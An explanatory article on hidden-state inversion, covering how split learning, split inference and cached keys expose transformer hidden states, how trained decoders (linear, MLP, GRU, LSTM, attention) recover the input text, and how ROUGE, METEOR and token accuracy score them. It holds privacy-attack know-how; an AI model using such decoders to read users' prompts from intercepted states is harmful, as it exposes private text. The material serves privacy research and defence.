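# Recovering text from a transformer's hidden states: how trained decoders compare

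## Hidden states and who can read them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, then revises those lists layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. The intermediate lists are its hidden states. They look like noise to a person, and engineers have often treated them as safer to share than the original text. Hidden-state inversion is the attempt to recover that text from the hidden states, often with a second neural network, called an inversion model or decoder, trained on examples to match hidden states with words.

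How well a decoder can recover text from hidden states matters to anyone who sends them to another company's computers, and to researchers who want to know how much information about the input remains at a given depth in the model. If a decoder recovers more of the text than it could guess from knowledge of ordinary language alone, the extra must come from information about the input in the hidden states.

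### From text to hidden states

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers, or vector, for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the row for each token. Inversion at this stage is trivial for anyone who has the table, because they can find the row that matches a vector and read off the token.

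The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers (also called blocks). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, and this addition is the residual connection. If h₀ is a token's embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP at each layer, then the hidden state after layer n is

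hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and point out that information added to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. That gives some reason to expect the original token to be readable many layers up, but they also saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons remove information by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. By the middle of the model, a token's hidden state also holds information about the tokens before it and about what might come next, mixed with whatever remains of the token itself.

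The hidden states after one layer form a grid, with one row per token and as many columns as the model is wide. LLaMA 2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and LLaMA 2-70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, according to *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023). A 500-token prompt in the 7B model therefore produces 500 × 4,096 numbers, about two million, after every layer. The grid keeps the same shape at every layer, so the model doesn't have to compress the text into a smaller space. Each row also has far more room than it needs to identify a token, since 17 bits are enough to pick one token out of 120,000 and 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision take up 65,536 bits.

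Terms vary between fields. Researchers in split learning say "smashed data" or "activations" for hidden states, and Dong and colleagues say "internal states".

### How hidden states leave a user's machine

If one computer runs the whole model, nobody else need ever see a hidden state. Large models often don't run that way.

Much of the work on inversion concerns split learning, which Gupta and Raskar introduced in 2018. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to hospitals that want to train a shared diagnostic model but may not pool patient records. Each hospital, called a client, keeps its raw records, runs them through the model's first few layers and sends only the output of those layers to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, works out the gradients (how the numbers would have to change to reduce the error) and sends back those for the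 layer where the model was cut. The client also does little computation. When 100 clients trained an image classifier, each needed about 0.15 trillion operations, against 29.4 trillion under federated learning, where every client trains the full model.

The split point is the layer whose output the client sends to the server. With a single split point, the server needs the labels, or correct answers, to compute the error. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that sending the labels for a language model gives the server the training text, because the labels are that same text shifted by one token. The usual remedy is a U-shaped split in three parts, in which the client keeps the last layers as well as the first, but this doubles the network traffic.

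Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, illustrate this with LLaMA2-chat-7B. The client holds the embedding layer, the first two of the 32 blocks, the last two, and the final output layers. The server holds the 28 blocks in between. In every training step, the client sends the hidden states from block 2 to the server, and the server returns those from block 30. Gradients then follow the same path in reverse. The server computes all the hidden states between those two points, so the client's choice of split point determines only how shallow a state the server can see.

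This set-up leaks the client's private training text. Split inference divides a trained model between machines in the same way, which puts the user's prompt at risk. A phone or office computer runs the early layers and a remote server runs the rest, or several servers each run part of a model too big for any one of them. Dong and colleagues mention PETAL, which spreads models of up to 405 billion parameters over several servers. The exchange between machines repeats for each new token the model generates.

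Vectors computed from hidden states are also kept in storage. To avoid repeating work, a model that generates text caches two vectors per token at each layer, a key and a value, both computed from that layer's input. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shadow in the Cache* that services normally encrypt the traffic between user and server but store this cache and move it between machines in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of it would be too slow. Even services that run the model inside protected hardware may keep the cache outside it, where the cloud provider can read it. In older models such as LLaMA-7B, the matrices that produce keys and values are square, and an attacker who has the model can multiply by the inverse matrix to recover the layer's input. Llama 3 and most newer models use smaller, non-square matrices, which have no unique inverse. Even when the matrix can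 be inverted, the result is token embeddings only at the first layer. At deeper layers it is hidden states, from which the attacker must still recover the text.

When a service shares cached states between customers, an attacker can learn about another customer's prompt without seeing any vectors. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attackers who send guesses at the prompt and observe which ones the service can answer from its cache.

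A company might also let an outside safety auditor read hidden states without showing the auditor any prompts, because states in deep layers are useful for spotting factual errors, jailbreaks and backdoors. Dong and colleagues treat such an auditor as a possible attacker, who could secretly keep the states and decode them later. Someone with physical access to the device running the model may also be able to recover hidden states. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), attackers estimate a hidden state from the device's electromagnetic emissions, then decode the user's prompt from the estimate.

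### What the attacker knows

Most studies assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and returns correct results but keeps what it receives and tries to read it. A server willing to cheat during training can do more. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes feature-space hijacking, in which the server picks a target form for the hidden states and trains a network to decode that form. An honest-but-curious server cannot influence the hidden states, and its chances of reading them depend heavily on how much it knows about the layers that produced them.

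With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and every weight of those layers. It can run its own copy on as much text as it likes, record the resulting hidden states, and train a decoder on the pairs. It can also compute gradients through the copy and use them to search directly for an input that produces the hidden states it observed. This level of access is plausible in PETAL, where servers need access to the whole model because they choose their layers as the load shifts.

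Qin and colleagues defined semi-white-box access for fine-tuning. The server has the architecture and the original pretrained weights, which are often public or the server's own, but not the weights after the client's fine-tuning. The attacker trains its decoder on the original model and applies it to the fine-tuned one. This works only if fine-tuning changes the early layers little, an assumption that Qin and colleagues call "Not-too-far". They also give the server the returning gradients, which a decoder of hidden states doesn't use, so the results of their full attack are separate from those of their decoder alone.

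Black-box access is a looser term. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean that the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights and cannot compute gradients through the model. Most black-box attackers in this literature can still submit their own texts and see the resulting hidden states, so they can collect training pairs for a decoder but cannot run a gradient search on the model itself. Dong and colleagues partly got round this limit. Because few organisations train a large model from scratch, their attacker first checks whether the target derives from a public model and, if so, searches on a substitute. An attacker who also can't submit texts is in a much weaker position.

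In all three cases, the attacker must train the decoder on text they own, called auxiliary text. This text may or may not resemble what the victim writes.

### Three problems that share a name

"Inversion" covers several tasks, and a score on one says little about another.

The main subject here is recovering text from one vector per token. The attacker has every token's hidden state from some layer, so it knows the number and order of the tokens. It must still identify the token at each position.

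Other attackers get a single vector for the whole text. Search engines and classifiers often use sentence embeddings, which a model makes by averaging its hidden states or keeping only the last one. The attacker then has to recover the words, their order and the text's length from far fewer numbers. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) fed such a vector to a generative language model in place of its first token, and the model wrote out the sentence. The attackers in the side-channel attack on edge devices also decode the prompt from one hidden state.

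Prompts can also be recovered from a model's outputs, without access to its internals. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recover hidden prompts from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens over several steps. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses only the generated text. It uses one answer to recover a user's prompt and many to recover the operator's standing instructions.

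In the wider privacy literature, "model inversion" usually means reconstructing the data a model was trained on, which is how Zhou and colleagues define it. Hidden-state inversion instead recovers the text the model is processing.

For any of these tasks, a trained decoder learns from example pairs and then processes each new set of vectors without searching. A search attack instead runs candidate inputs through a copy of the target model and keeps changing them until the result matches what the attacker observed.

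### Early work on images and sentence embeddings

*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) includes both approaches and was the first systematic study of whether a participant in split inference can recover the input. The models were small image classifiers, not transformers. The white-box attack started from a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels until the model's intermediate output matched the observed one, with a penalty for jagged images. The black-box attack trained an "Inverse-Network" to map intermediate outputs back to pictures. For an attacker who could not query the system, He and colleagues trained a stand-in for the missing early layers to classify images correctly when joined to the later layers the attacker already held, then ran the pixel search on the stand-in.

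They scored results by structural similarity, where 1 means two pictures look the same, and counted anything under 0.3 as unrecognisable. The scores at three split points on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, were as follows.

| Attack | 1st convolutional layer | 4th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, white-box | 0.9960 | 0.6940 | 0.1625 |
| Inverse-Network, trained on the model's own training images | 0.9993 | 0.6939 | 0.3124 |
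| Inverse-Network, trained on other images of the same kind | 0.9992 | 0.6802 | 0.2196 |
| Inverse-Network, trained on random noise | 0.9996 | 0.2930 | 0.0440 |
| Search on a stand-in, no queries (original training images, known architecture) | 0.9104 | 0.1752 | 0.0419 |

At the first layer, the attack worked equally well whatever data it was trained on, even noise, but by the fourth layer its success depended on the training data. Recovery also fell with depth under every attack. He and colleagues advised system designers to keep at least one fully connected layer on the trusted side, because such a layer mixes information from the whole image and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. A transformer also mixes information across tokens, but its hidden states never get narrower, so the advice would need new evidence before being applied to language models.

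Song and Raghunathan (2020) extended this work to text in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*. They attacked sentence embeddings to recover the set of words in each sentence, and left word order as an open problem. They measured success on 100,000 sentences from a corpus of books using F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of true words found. The trained decoder was a small recurrent network that predicted the words one after another. It was trained on 200,000 other sentences from the same corpus.

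On averaged hidden states from BERT's top layer, a direct white-box search scored 0.87 out of 100. Song and Raghunathan then learned a linear map from the top-layer embedding to the average of the sentence's word vectors and searched for words to fit that average, which raised the score to 49.72. The trained decoder, which had no access to BERT's weights, scored 59.76, or 55.31 when it was trained on Wikipedia instead of books. All these attacks used embeddings from the same model, yet the direct search alone would have suggested that BERT's top layer keeps almost nothing of the words. A low score for one decoder therefore cannot by itself show that the information is gone.

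## How the decoders work and are trained

How much text a decoder recovers depends on its architecture and its training text. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares five decoders, each of which takes one hidden state per token and returns one token per position. The decoders differ in which hidden states they use for each position and how they combine them, but all five are trained with the same procedure.

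### The training procedure

The attacker trains a decoder on hidden states whose text they already know. They can't get these from the victim, so they make their own. Chen and colleagues begin by copying the client's part of the target model. By default, this copy consists of the embedding layer and the first six blocks, with the public pretrained weights.

They then freeze the copy, so training changes only the decoder. If the copy could change too, training would push it towards hidden states that are easy to decode but no longer resemble the ones the client sends.

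The pretrained weights can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues also tested an older attack whose copy has the same structure as the client's layers but not their pretrained weights. Against LLaMA2-chat-7B fine-tuned on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, this attack scored 32.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, while the decoder trained with pretrained weights scored 82.8. On programming examples, the scores were much closer, at 60.3 and 65.1. Both decoders had learned from news articles, which probably prepared neither well for code.

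An attacker who can't obtain the early layers' weights can't make this copy. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system that runs the first and last layers of Mistral 7B on a user's own machine and the rest in the cloud. Cunningham's privacy analysis assumes that the cloud provider lacks the local layers' weights. Because Mistral 7B is a public model, Cunningham adds that each organisation would have to alter its local layers for this assumption to hold.

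With the copy in place, the attacker runs auxiliary text through it and records the hidden states. Suppose they process B texts at a time, each S tokens long, on a model of width H with a vocabulary of V tokens. The data then has these shapes:

- token numbers going into the copy: B × S
- hidden states coming out of the copy: B × S × H
- scores coming out of the decoder: B × S × V

For two texts of 512 tokens each, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the copy produces about 4.2 million numbers. The decoder produces about 32.8 million scores, one for every vocabulary entry at every position.

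In *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs*, Ramesh, Murugaiyan and Dass (2026) treat each position as a separate training example, pairing a hidden state with its token. They remove the padding tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, because a decoder could otherwise get credit for recognising padding. They also train a separate decoder for every layer they attack. Cunningham puts one hidden state from Mistral 7B at about 8 kilobytes, so storing the examples for a million tokens of auxiliary text would take about 8 gigabytes. An attacker can avoid storing them by recomputing the hidden states for each batch.

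Chen and colleagues usually train their decoders on almost 20,000 news passages. They used software to mark names, dates, places and other sensitive details, then had GPT-4 replace these with random alternatives. The altered passages imitate a good public dataset that an attacker might find. *SplitLLM*, the code they released with the paper, simulates the client and the server on one machine, so they can record the output of any block.

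### The loss

The decoder turns its scores at each position into probabilities that add up to 1. If yₜ[v] is the score for token v at position t, then the probability is

pₜ(v) = exp(yₜ[v]) / Σᵤ exp(yₜ[u])

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The training loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true tokens xₜ, averaged over all N positions in the batch:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ(xₜ)

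The loss at each position depends only on the probability the decoder gives the true token. The loss is about 10.4 if the decoder spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, 0.69 if it gives the true token a probability of 50%, and 0.01 if it gives it 99%.

At one position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score for token v is pₜ(v) − 1 if v is the true token and pₜ(v) otherwise. Each training step therefore raises the score of the true token and lowers the score of every other token. If a token never occurs in the auxiliary text, training only lowers its score, and the decoder has no examples to learn its hidden states from. An attacker who wants to recover drug names, for example, should train on text that contains them. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that their decoder mostly learns what each token's hidden states look like, rather than a general rule for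 undoing the model's layers.

A standard optimiser then adjusts the decoder's weights. Ramesh and colleagues use AdamW for a fixed number of passes through the training examples. Chen and colleagues train their default decoder with dropout, which zeroes a random tenth of the numbers passing through part of the network at each training step so that the decoder doesn't depend on a few of them.

After training, the attacker gives the decoder the observed hidden states, takes the highest-scoring token at each position, and uses the tokeniser to turn these tokens into text. Decoding these states relies on the "Not-too-far" assumption, because the decoder never trained on states from the fine-tuned layers.

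The decoder is trained much like a language model, whose last layer also turns a vector into one score per vocabulary entry and is trained with the same loss. Chen and colleagues point out that the main difference is the label, which is the current token for the decoder and the next token for the language model.

### One token for every position

Given 500 hidden states, all of these decoders return exactly 500 tokens in a single pass. If token 40 is wrong, token 41 is still in the right place. The decoder also doesn't take its own output as input, so a wrong token can't affect later predictions. In a decoder that generates text word by word, such as the recurrent network that Song and Raghunathan used on sentence embeddings, each word affects the next, and leaving one out shifts everything after it.

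The drawback is that the decoder chooses each token independently of its choices at other positions. It can therefore return "the the", or half of a long word followed by half of a different one.

### Decoders that use one hidden state at a time

The simplest decoder is a linear map. If hₜ is the hidden state for token t at the layer under attack, its scores are

yₜ = W hₜ + b

W is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and b holds an adjustable constant, or bias, for each token. To score a token, the decoder multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that token's row, sums the products and adds the token's bias.

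A linear decoder can recover tokens exactly from unaltered embeddings. The squared distance between hₜ and a token's embedding eᵥ is |hₜ|² − 2eᵥ·hₜ + |eᵥ|². Since |hₜ|² is the same for every token, the nearest embedding is the one with the highest value of eᵥ·hₜ − |eᵥ|²/2. A linear decoder computes this value when the rows of W are the token embeddings and the biases are −|eᵥ|²/2.

Deeper in the model, the layers have added a sum uₜ to the true token's embedding, so hₜ = eₓ + uₜ. The decoder still prefers the true token x to another token v if

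(wₓ − wᵥ)·eₓ + bₓ − bᵥ > (wᵥ − wₓ)·uₜ

where wₓ and wᵥ are their rows in W. Training can find rows that give little weight to the directions in which the layers usually write, and a space of 4,096 dimensions leaves a lot of room for that. The method fails when the layers write in the same directions that distinguish one token from another, and do so differently in different contexts. A linear map therefore suits the case in which each token's identity remains in its own hidden state, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

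A token-wise MLP adds a step in between:

yₜ = W₂ ReLU(W₁hₜ + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each intermediate number is positive for some hidden states and zero for others. This lets the decoder treat the same direction differently depending on what else the state contains. An MLP still works only if the token's identity is in its own hidden state, but the identity can be encoded in a more complicated way. Ramesh and colleagues use this design with one intermediate layer.

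Even a decoder that uses one hidden state at a time gets some context. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defines the causal attention found in models like LLaMA, in which the state at each position depends only on its own token and all earlier ones. The target model has therefore already mixed earlier words into hₜ, but the decoder cannot compare hₜ with neighboring states to work out which part came from which word.

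### Recurrent decoders

A recurrent network moves through the text in order and carries a vector of its own, sₜ, from one position to the next. Textbooks call this vector a hidden state as well, but it belongs to the decoder and not to the target model. At each position, the network combines the new hₜ with the vector it carried over, and an output layer turns the result into scores:

yₜ = W sₜ + b

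The network controls this mixing with gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number multiplies the matching item in another list and so sets how much of that item is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The network computes the gates from hₜ and sₜ₋₁, so their values differ from one position to the next.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two gates. In the version that PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, provides, the equations are

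rₜ = σ(W_r hₜ + U_r sₜ₋₁ + b_r)
zₜ = σ(W_z hₜ + U_z sₜ₋₁ + b_z)
nₜ = tanh(W_n hₜ + b_n + rₜ ⊙ (U_n sₜ₋₁ + c_n))
sₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ nₜ + zₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. The W and U matrices and the constants b and c are learned in training. The network computes a draft of the new vector, nₜ. The reset gate rₜ controls how much the old vector, sₜ₋₁, contributes to the draft, and the update gate zₜ controls how much of the old vector is kept instead of the draft. The original GRU applied the reset gate to sₜ₋₁ before multiplying by U_n, but both versions use matrices of the same size.

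The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older and keeps two vectors, a memory cₜ and an output sₜ:

iₜ = σ(W_i hₜ + U_i sₜ₋₁ + b_i)
fₜ = σ(W_f hₜ + U_f sₜ₋₁ + b_f)
oₜ = σ(W_o hₜ + U_o sₜ₋₁ + b_o)
gₜ = tanh(W_g hₜ + U_g sₜ₋₁ + b_g)
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
sₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate iₜ sets how much new information enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the memory the network uses at this position. An LSTM can therefore keep more of its old memory while also taking in more new information, which a GRU can't do because it has to take in less whenever it keeps more.

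Both networks use all the hidden states from the start of the text up to position t. This helps if earlier states, most likely nearby ones, make the current one easier to decode. A bidirectional GRU adds a second network that runs from the end of the text to the beginning, and joins the two networks' vectors before the output layer, so it can use every hidden state. Later states can be useful even when the target model has causal attention. Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads that copy information about one token into the position after it, so the state at position t + 1 may also contain information about token t.

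To see which hidden states a one-directional GRU uses, Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each hidden state from LLaMA2's sixth layer affected each recovered token in one example from PIQA. Most of the effect came from the token's own state, with some from the few before it. LLaMA2's next-token predictions drew on a much wider stretch of text. They conclude that the GRU works mainly from individual hidden states and less from relations between them. This is only one example, but it suggests that the GRU's ability to carry information over long distances contributes little to recovering the text.

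A GRU can also work without context. If both gates are at zero, its equations reduce to sₜ = tanh(W_n hₜ + b_n), which together with the output layer is a token-wise MLP with tanh in place of ReLU. A GRU that outscores a linear map may therefore do so because of the tanh and not the earlier hidden states. Separating these two explanations would require comparing the GRU with a token-wise MLP of the same width, which is not among the five designs that Chen and colleagues compared.

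### A self-attention layer

Self-attention lets each position draw directly on any other, however far away. As *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) sets out, the layer multiplies each hidden state by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

qₜ = W_Q hₜ, kⱼ = W_K hⱼ, vⱼ = W_V hⱼ

The query at position t is then compared with the key at every position j, and the results become weights that add up to 1. With d as the length of each query and key, the rest of the decoder is

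aₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qₜ·kₘ/√d)
yₜ = W (Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ) + b

This design suits cases where distant hidden states help identify a token, such as when a name appears several times and one of its states is easier to decode than the others.

Attention makes the decoder's task harder when the current state already holds most of the answer, because the layer has to give that state most of the weight to use it. If all the other positions have equal comparison scores, giving one position 90% of the weight requires its score to exceed theirs by about 6 in a text of 50 tokens and by about 8.4 in a text of 512. Transformers avoid this problem with residual connections.

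Another difficulty is that the equations above don't account for word order, so shuffling the hidden states shuffles the output in the same way. Unless the designer adds a positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, the layer can identify the previous token only from clues in the hidden states. These clues are indirect in LLaMA 2, because the model applies positional information inside its own attention layers and doesn't add it to the hidden states. Chen and colleagues describe their attention decoder only as a single self-attention layer and don't mention a positional encoding. A poor score from this decoder would therefore be weak evidence that distant hidden states are useless.

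### How large each decoder is

The number of weights follows from the shapes of the matrices. PyTorch stores a GRU's input weights as a matrix with three times as many rows as the GRU is wide and one column for each number in its input. For a width of 256 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that is 3 × 256 × 4,096, or about 3.1 million weights. The matrices that act on the carried vector add another 0.2 million. The output layer is the largest part, with 256 × 32,000, or about 8.2 million weights.

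The counts in the table are calculated from matrix shapes in this way and don't come from any of the papers. They are in millions, for hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a 32,000-token vocabulary.

| Decoder | States used for token t | Before output layer | Output layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | its own | 0 | 131.1 | 131.1 |
| MLP, one layer of 2,048 | its own | 8.4 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
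| GRU, width 256 | its own and earlier | 3.3 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| LSTM, width 256 | its own and earlier | 4.5 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| Bidirectional GRU, width 256 each way | all | 6.7 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| Self-attention, width 256 | all | 3.1 | 8.2 | 11.3 |
| Self-attention, width 4,096 | all | 50.3 | 131.1 | 181.4 |

The totals leave out biases, which are few by comparison. The recurrent-layer code in Caffe2's Python API uses two sets of biases where the standard definition needs one, but even then a GRU of width 256 has only 1,536 of them.

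Chen and colleagues give a width of 256 for their GRU but no widths for the LSTM, the bidirectional GRU or the attention layer. The rows for those three are therefore only examples, as is the MLP row. Depending on its width, the attention decoder could be smaller than the GRU or about 16 times larger.

The linear map is the simplest design and also one of the largest. It has over 11 times as many weights as the GRU because it connects all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state directly to all 32,000 tokens, whereas the GRU first compresses each hidden state into 256 numbers. So if the GRU recovers more text, that can't be because it has more weights.

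Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that compressing hidden states into the GRU's 256 numbers needn't lose much information. They trained one matrix to shrink the hidden states from LLaMA2's sixth layer and a second to expand them back to full width as accurately as possible, then attacked the shrunken version. The decoder still scored about 40 out of 100 on ROUGE-L with only 32 numbers per token, and over 60 with 128. The shrinking matrix was trained to preserve the whole hidden state, whereas a GRU can learn to keep only what identifies the token, so it should use its 256 numbers more efficiently.

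### One sentence through two decoders

If each word is one token, the copied layers turn the sentence "The river bank flooded" into four hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The scores and gate settings that follow are invented to show the steps.

The linear decoder multiplies each of the four states by W to get 32,000 scores per state. For "The" and "river", the true token has the highest score by a wide margin. The state for "bank" is harder to decode because the target model's attention has added information about "river" to it, some of which points in the same direction as the row of W for "shore". The decoder gives "shore" a score of 6.3 and "bank" 6.1, with every other token far behind. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 55% and 45%, so the decoder chooses "shore". In training, this position would have a loss of 0.80, and the next adjustment to W would raise the score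 for "bank" and lower the score for "shore". But if changing the row for "shore" causes errors in other sentences, there may be no single W that decodes all of them correctly.

The GRU starts with a vector of zeros and processes the states for "The" and "river" in turn, so its carried vector contains information about "river" when it reaches "bank". Suppose that positive values of one of the vector's 256 numbers favour "bank" and negative values favour "shore". The hidden state for "bank" contributes −0.1 to the draft of this number, which alone would favour "shore". The carried vector contributes 0.9, because the network has learned to correct for a preceding "river", and a reset gate of 0.8 reduces this to 0.72. The draft is therefore tanh(−0.1 + 0.72), or about 0.55. With an update gate of 0.1 and an old value of 0.2, the new value is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.52, and the output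 layer chooses "bank".

Both decoders then recover "flooded" from the fourth hidden state. The linear decoder's earlier mistake, "shore", doesn't affect this, because neither decoder takes its own output tokens as input. The GRU is still slightly more exposed to problems at earlier positions because it carries a vector forward. If the hidden state for "bank" had been badly distorted, some of the distortion would have stayed in that vector and could have affected the next few tokens.

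## What ROUGE, METEOR and token accuracy measure

Researchers score a decoder by comparing its output with the original text. Some count the matching tokens. Others join the tokens into words and use ROUGE or METEOR, which come from research on automatic summaries and translations. These scores allow some rewording, because two good translations of a sentence can use different words. In text recovery, only the original text is correct, so allowing rewording can hide mistakes.

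The examples below use the true sentence "the nurse gave the patient two white pills" and count each of its eight words as one token. Suppose a decoder swaps two words and returns "the nurse gave the patient white two pills".

### Counting tokens

Token accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right token:

token accuracy = (1/N) Σₜ 1[x̂ₜ = xₜ]

N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the true token at position t, and x̂ₜ is the predicted one. The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The swap leaves six of the eight positions correct, so the token accuracy is 0.75.

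Exact match is the share of texts in which every token is right. The swapped sentence counts as a failure, just as a string of random words would.

Order-free token recovery ignores positions. If the token v occurs c(v) times in the true text and ĉ(v) times in the output, then

order-free recovery = (1/N) Σᵥ min(c(v), ĉ(v))

The swapped sentence scores 1.0. Taking the smaller of the two counts stops a decoder from raising its score by repeating words. If it returned "the" eight times, it would get credit for only two.

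### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores for comparing a computer's summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, in any order. If the true text has m words, the output has n, and M of them match, then

R = M/m, P = M/n, F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Recall, R, is the share of the true words that the decoder found, and precision, P, is the share of its output that was right. F1 combines the two, and is high only if both are. The swapped sentence has a ROUGE-1 of 1.0 because it has the same eight words as the true one.

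ROUGE-L takes word order into account. It uses the same formulas but replaces M with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that list has seven words ("the nurse gave the patient two pills"), so ROUGE-L is 7/8, or 0.875.

ROUGE-L counts only the longest list of matching words in the right order, which can make it harsh. In an example from Lin, the true text is "police killed the gunman" and the output is "the gunman police killed". All four words are right, but the longest list has only two, so the score is 0.5. The output "the gunman kill police" also scores 0.5, even though one of its words is wrong.

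### METEOR and BLEU

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed a score for translations that also accepts near matches. It pairs up words in three stages: first identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", then words that the dictionary database WordNet lists as synonyms. Each word can belong to only one pair. Precision and recall use the number of pairs, and METEOR combines them with most of the weight on recall:

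Fmean = 10PR/(R + 9P)

It then applies a penalty for broken word order. A chunk is a run of paired words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. The more chunks there are, the larger the penalty:

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks/pairs)³
METEOR = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

The swapped sentence has eight pairs in four chunks ("the nurse gave the patient", "white", "two" and "pills"). Fmean is 1, the penalty is 0.5 × (4/8)³ = 0.0625, and METEOR is about 0.94.

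Suppose the decoder gets the order right but returns "tablets" instead of "pills". WordNet lists the two as synonyms, so METEOR still finds eight pairs, now in a single chunk, and the score is 0.999, the same as for a perfect copy. Without the synonym stage, it would be 0.87. If the decoder makes both mistakes and returns "white two tablets", METEOR is 0.94, while ROUGE-L falls to 0.75 and token accuracy to 0.625. Whether METEOR's score is too high depends on what is being evaluated. The difference between pills and tablets matters little for a patient's privacy, but it should count as an error when testing whether the hidden state still identifies the token.

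BLEU, an older translation score, appears less often in this literature. It measures the precision of single words and of runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of these precisions, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Banerjee and Lavie point out that the geometric mean is zero if any of the precisions is zero, which makes BLEU unreliable for single sentences. For example, "Police kill the gunman" scores zero against "police killed the gunman" because no run of three words matches.

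The table gives each score for four faulty outputs. The third has "ten" in place of "two", and the last leaves out the first word.

| Score | Words swapped | "tablets" | "ten" | First word missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.865 | 0.885 |
| BLEU | 0.581 | 0.841 | 0.595 | 0.867 |
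| Token accuracy | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Order-free recovery | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a decoder leaves out the first word of an eight-word sentence, every later word shifts by one position, and token accuracy can drop to zero even though the other seven words are right. A decoder that writes its text freely can make this mistake, unlike one that returns one token per hidden state, so researchers usually judge free-writing decoders by ROUGE or a similar score.

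### Why numbers from different papers may not compare

Papers use "token accuracy" for different measurements. Qin and colleagues, who compared the five decoders, describe a "Token Recovery Rate" that ignores word order, but label it token accuracy in the table comparing the decoders. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses "token accuracy" for the share of positions with the correct token. On the swapped sentence, the first definition gives 1.0 and the second gives 0.75.

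Qin and colleagues' scores suggest that they ignored token order. If an output has one token per position, the positions that match form a common subsequence, so positional accuracy can't exceed ROUGE-L on the same tokens. Yet for all five decoders, the reported token accuracy is higher than ROUGE-L by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 100. This isn't conclusive, because ROUGE normally compares whole words. One wrong token in a three-token word makes the whole word count as wrong, which can also push ROUGE-L below token accuracy.

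Some columns in the appendix of Qin and colleagues' paper are probably in the wrong order. For the decoder alone, attacking LLaMA2 on news text, they report a ROUGE-L of 95.66 in the main results and a ROUGE-1 of 83.07 in the appendix. ROUGE-1 can't be lower than ROUGE-L for the same output, since any words that match in order also match when order is ignored. The appendix does contain a 95.66, but under the heading for encyclopedia text.

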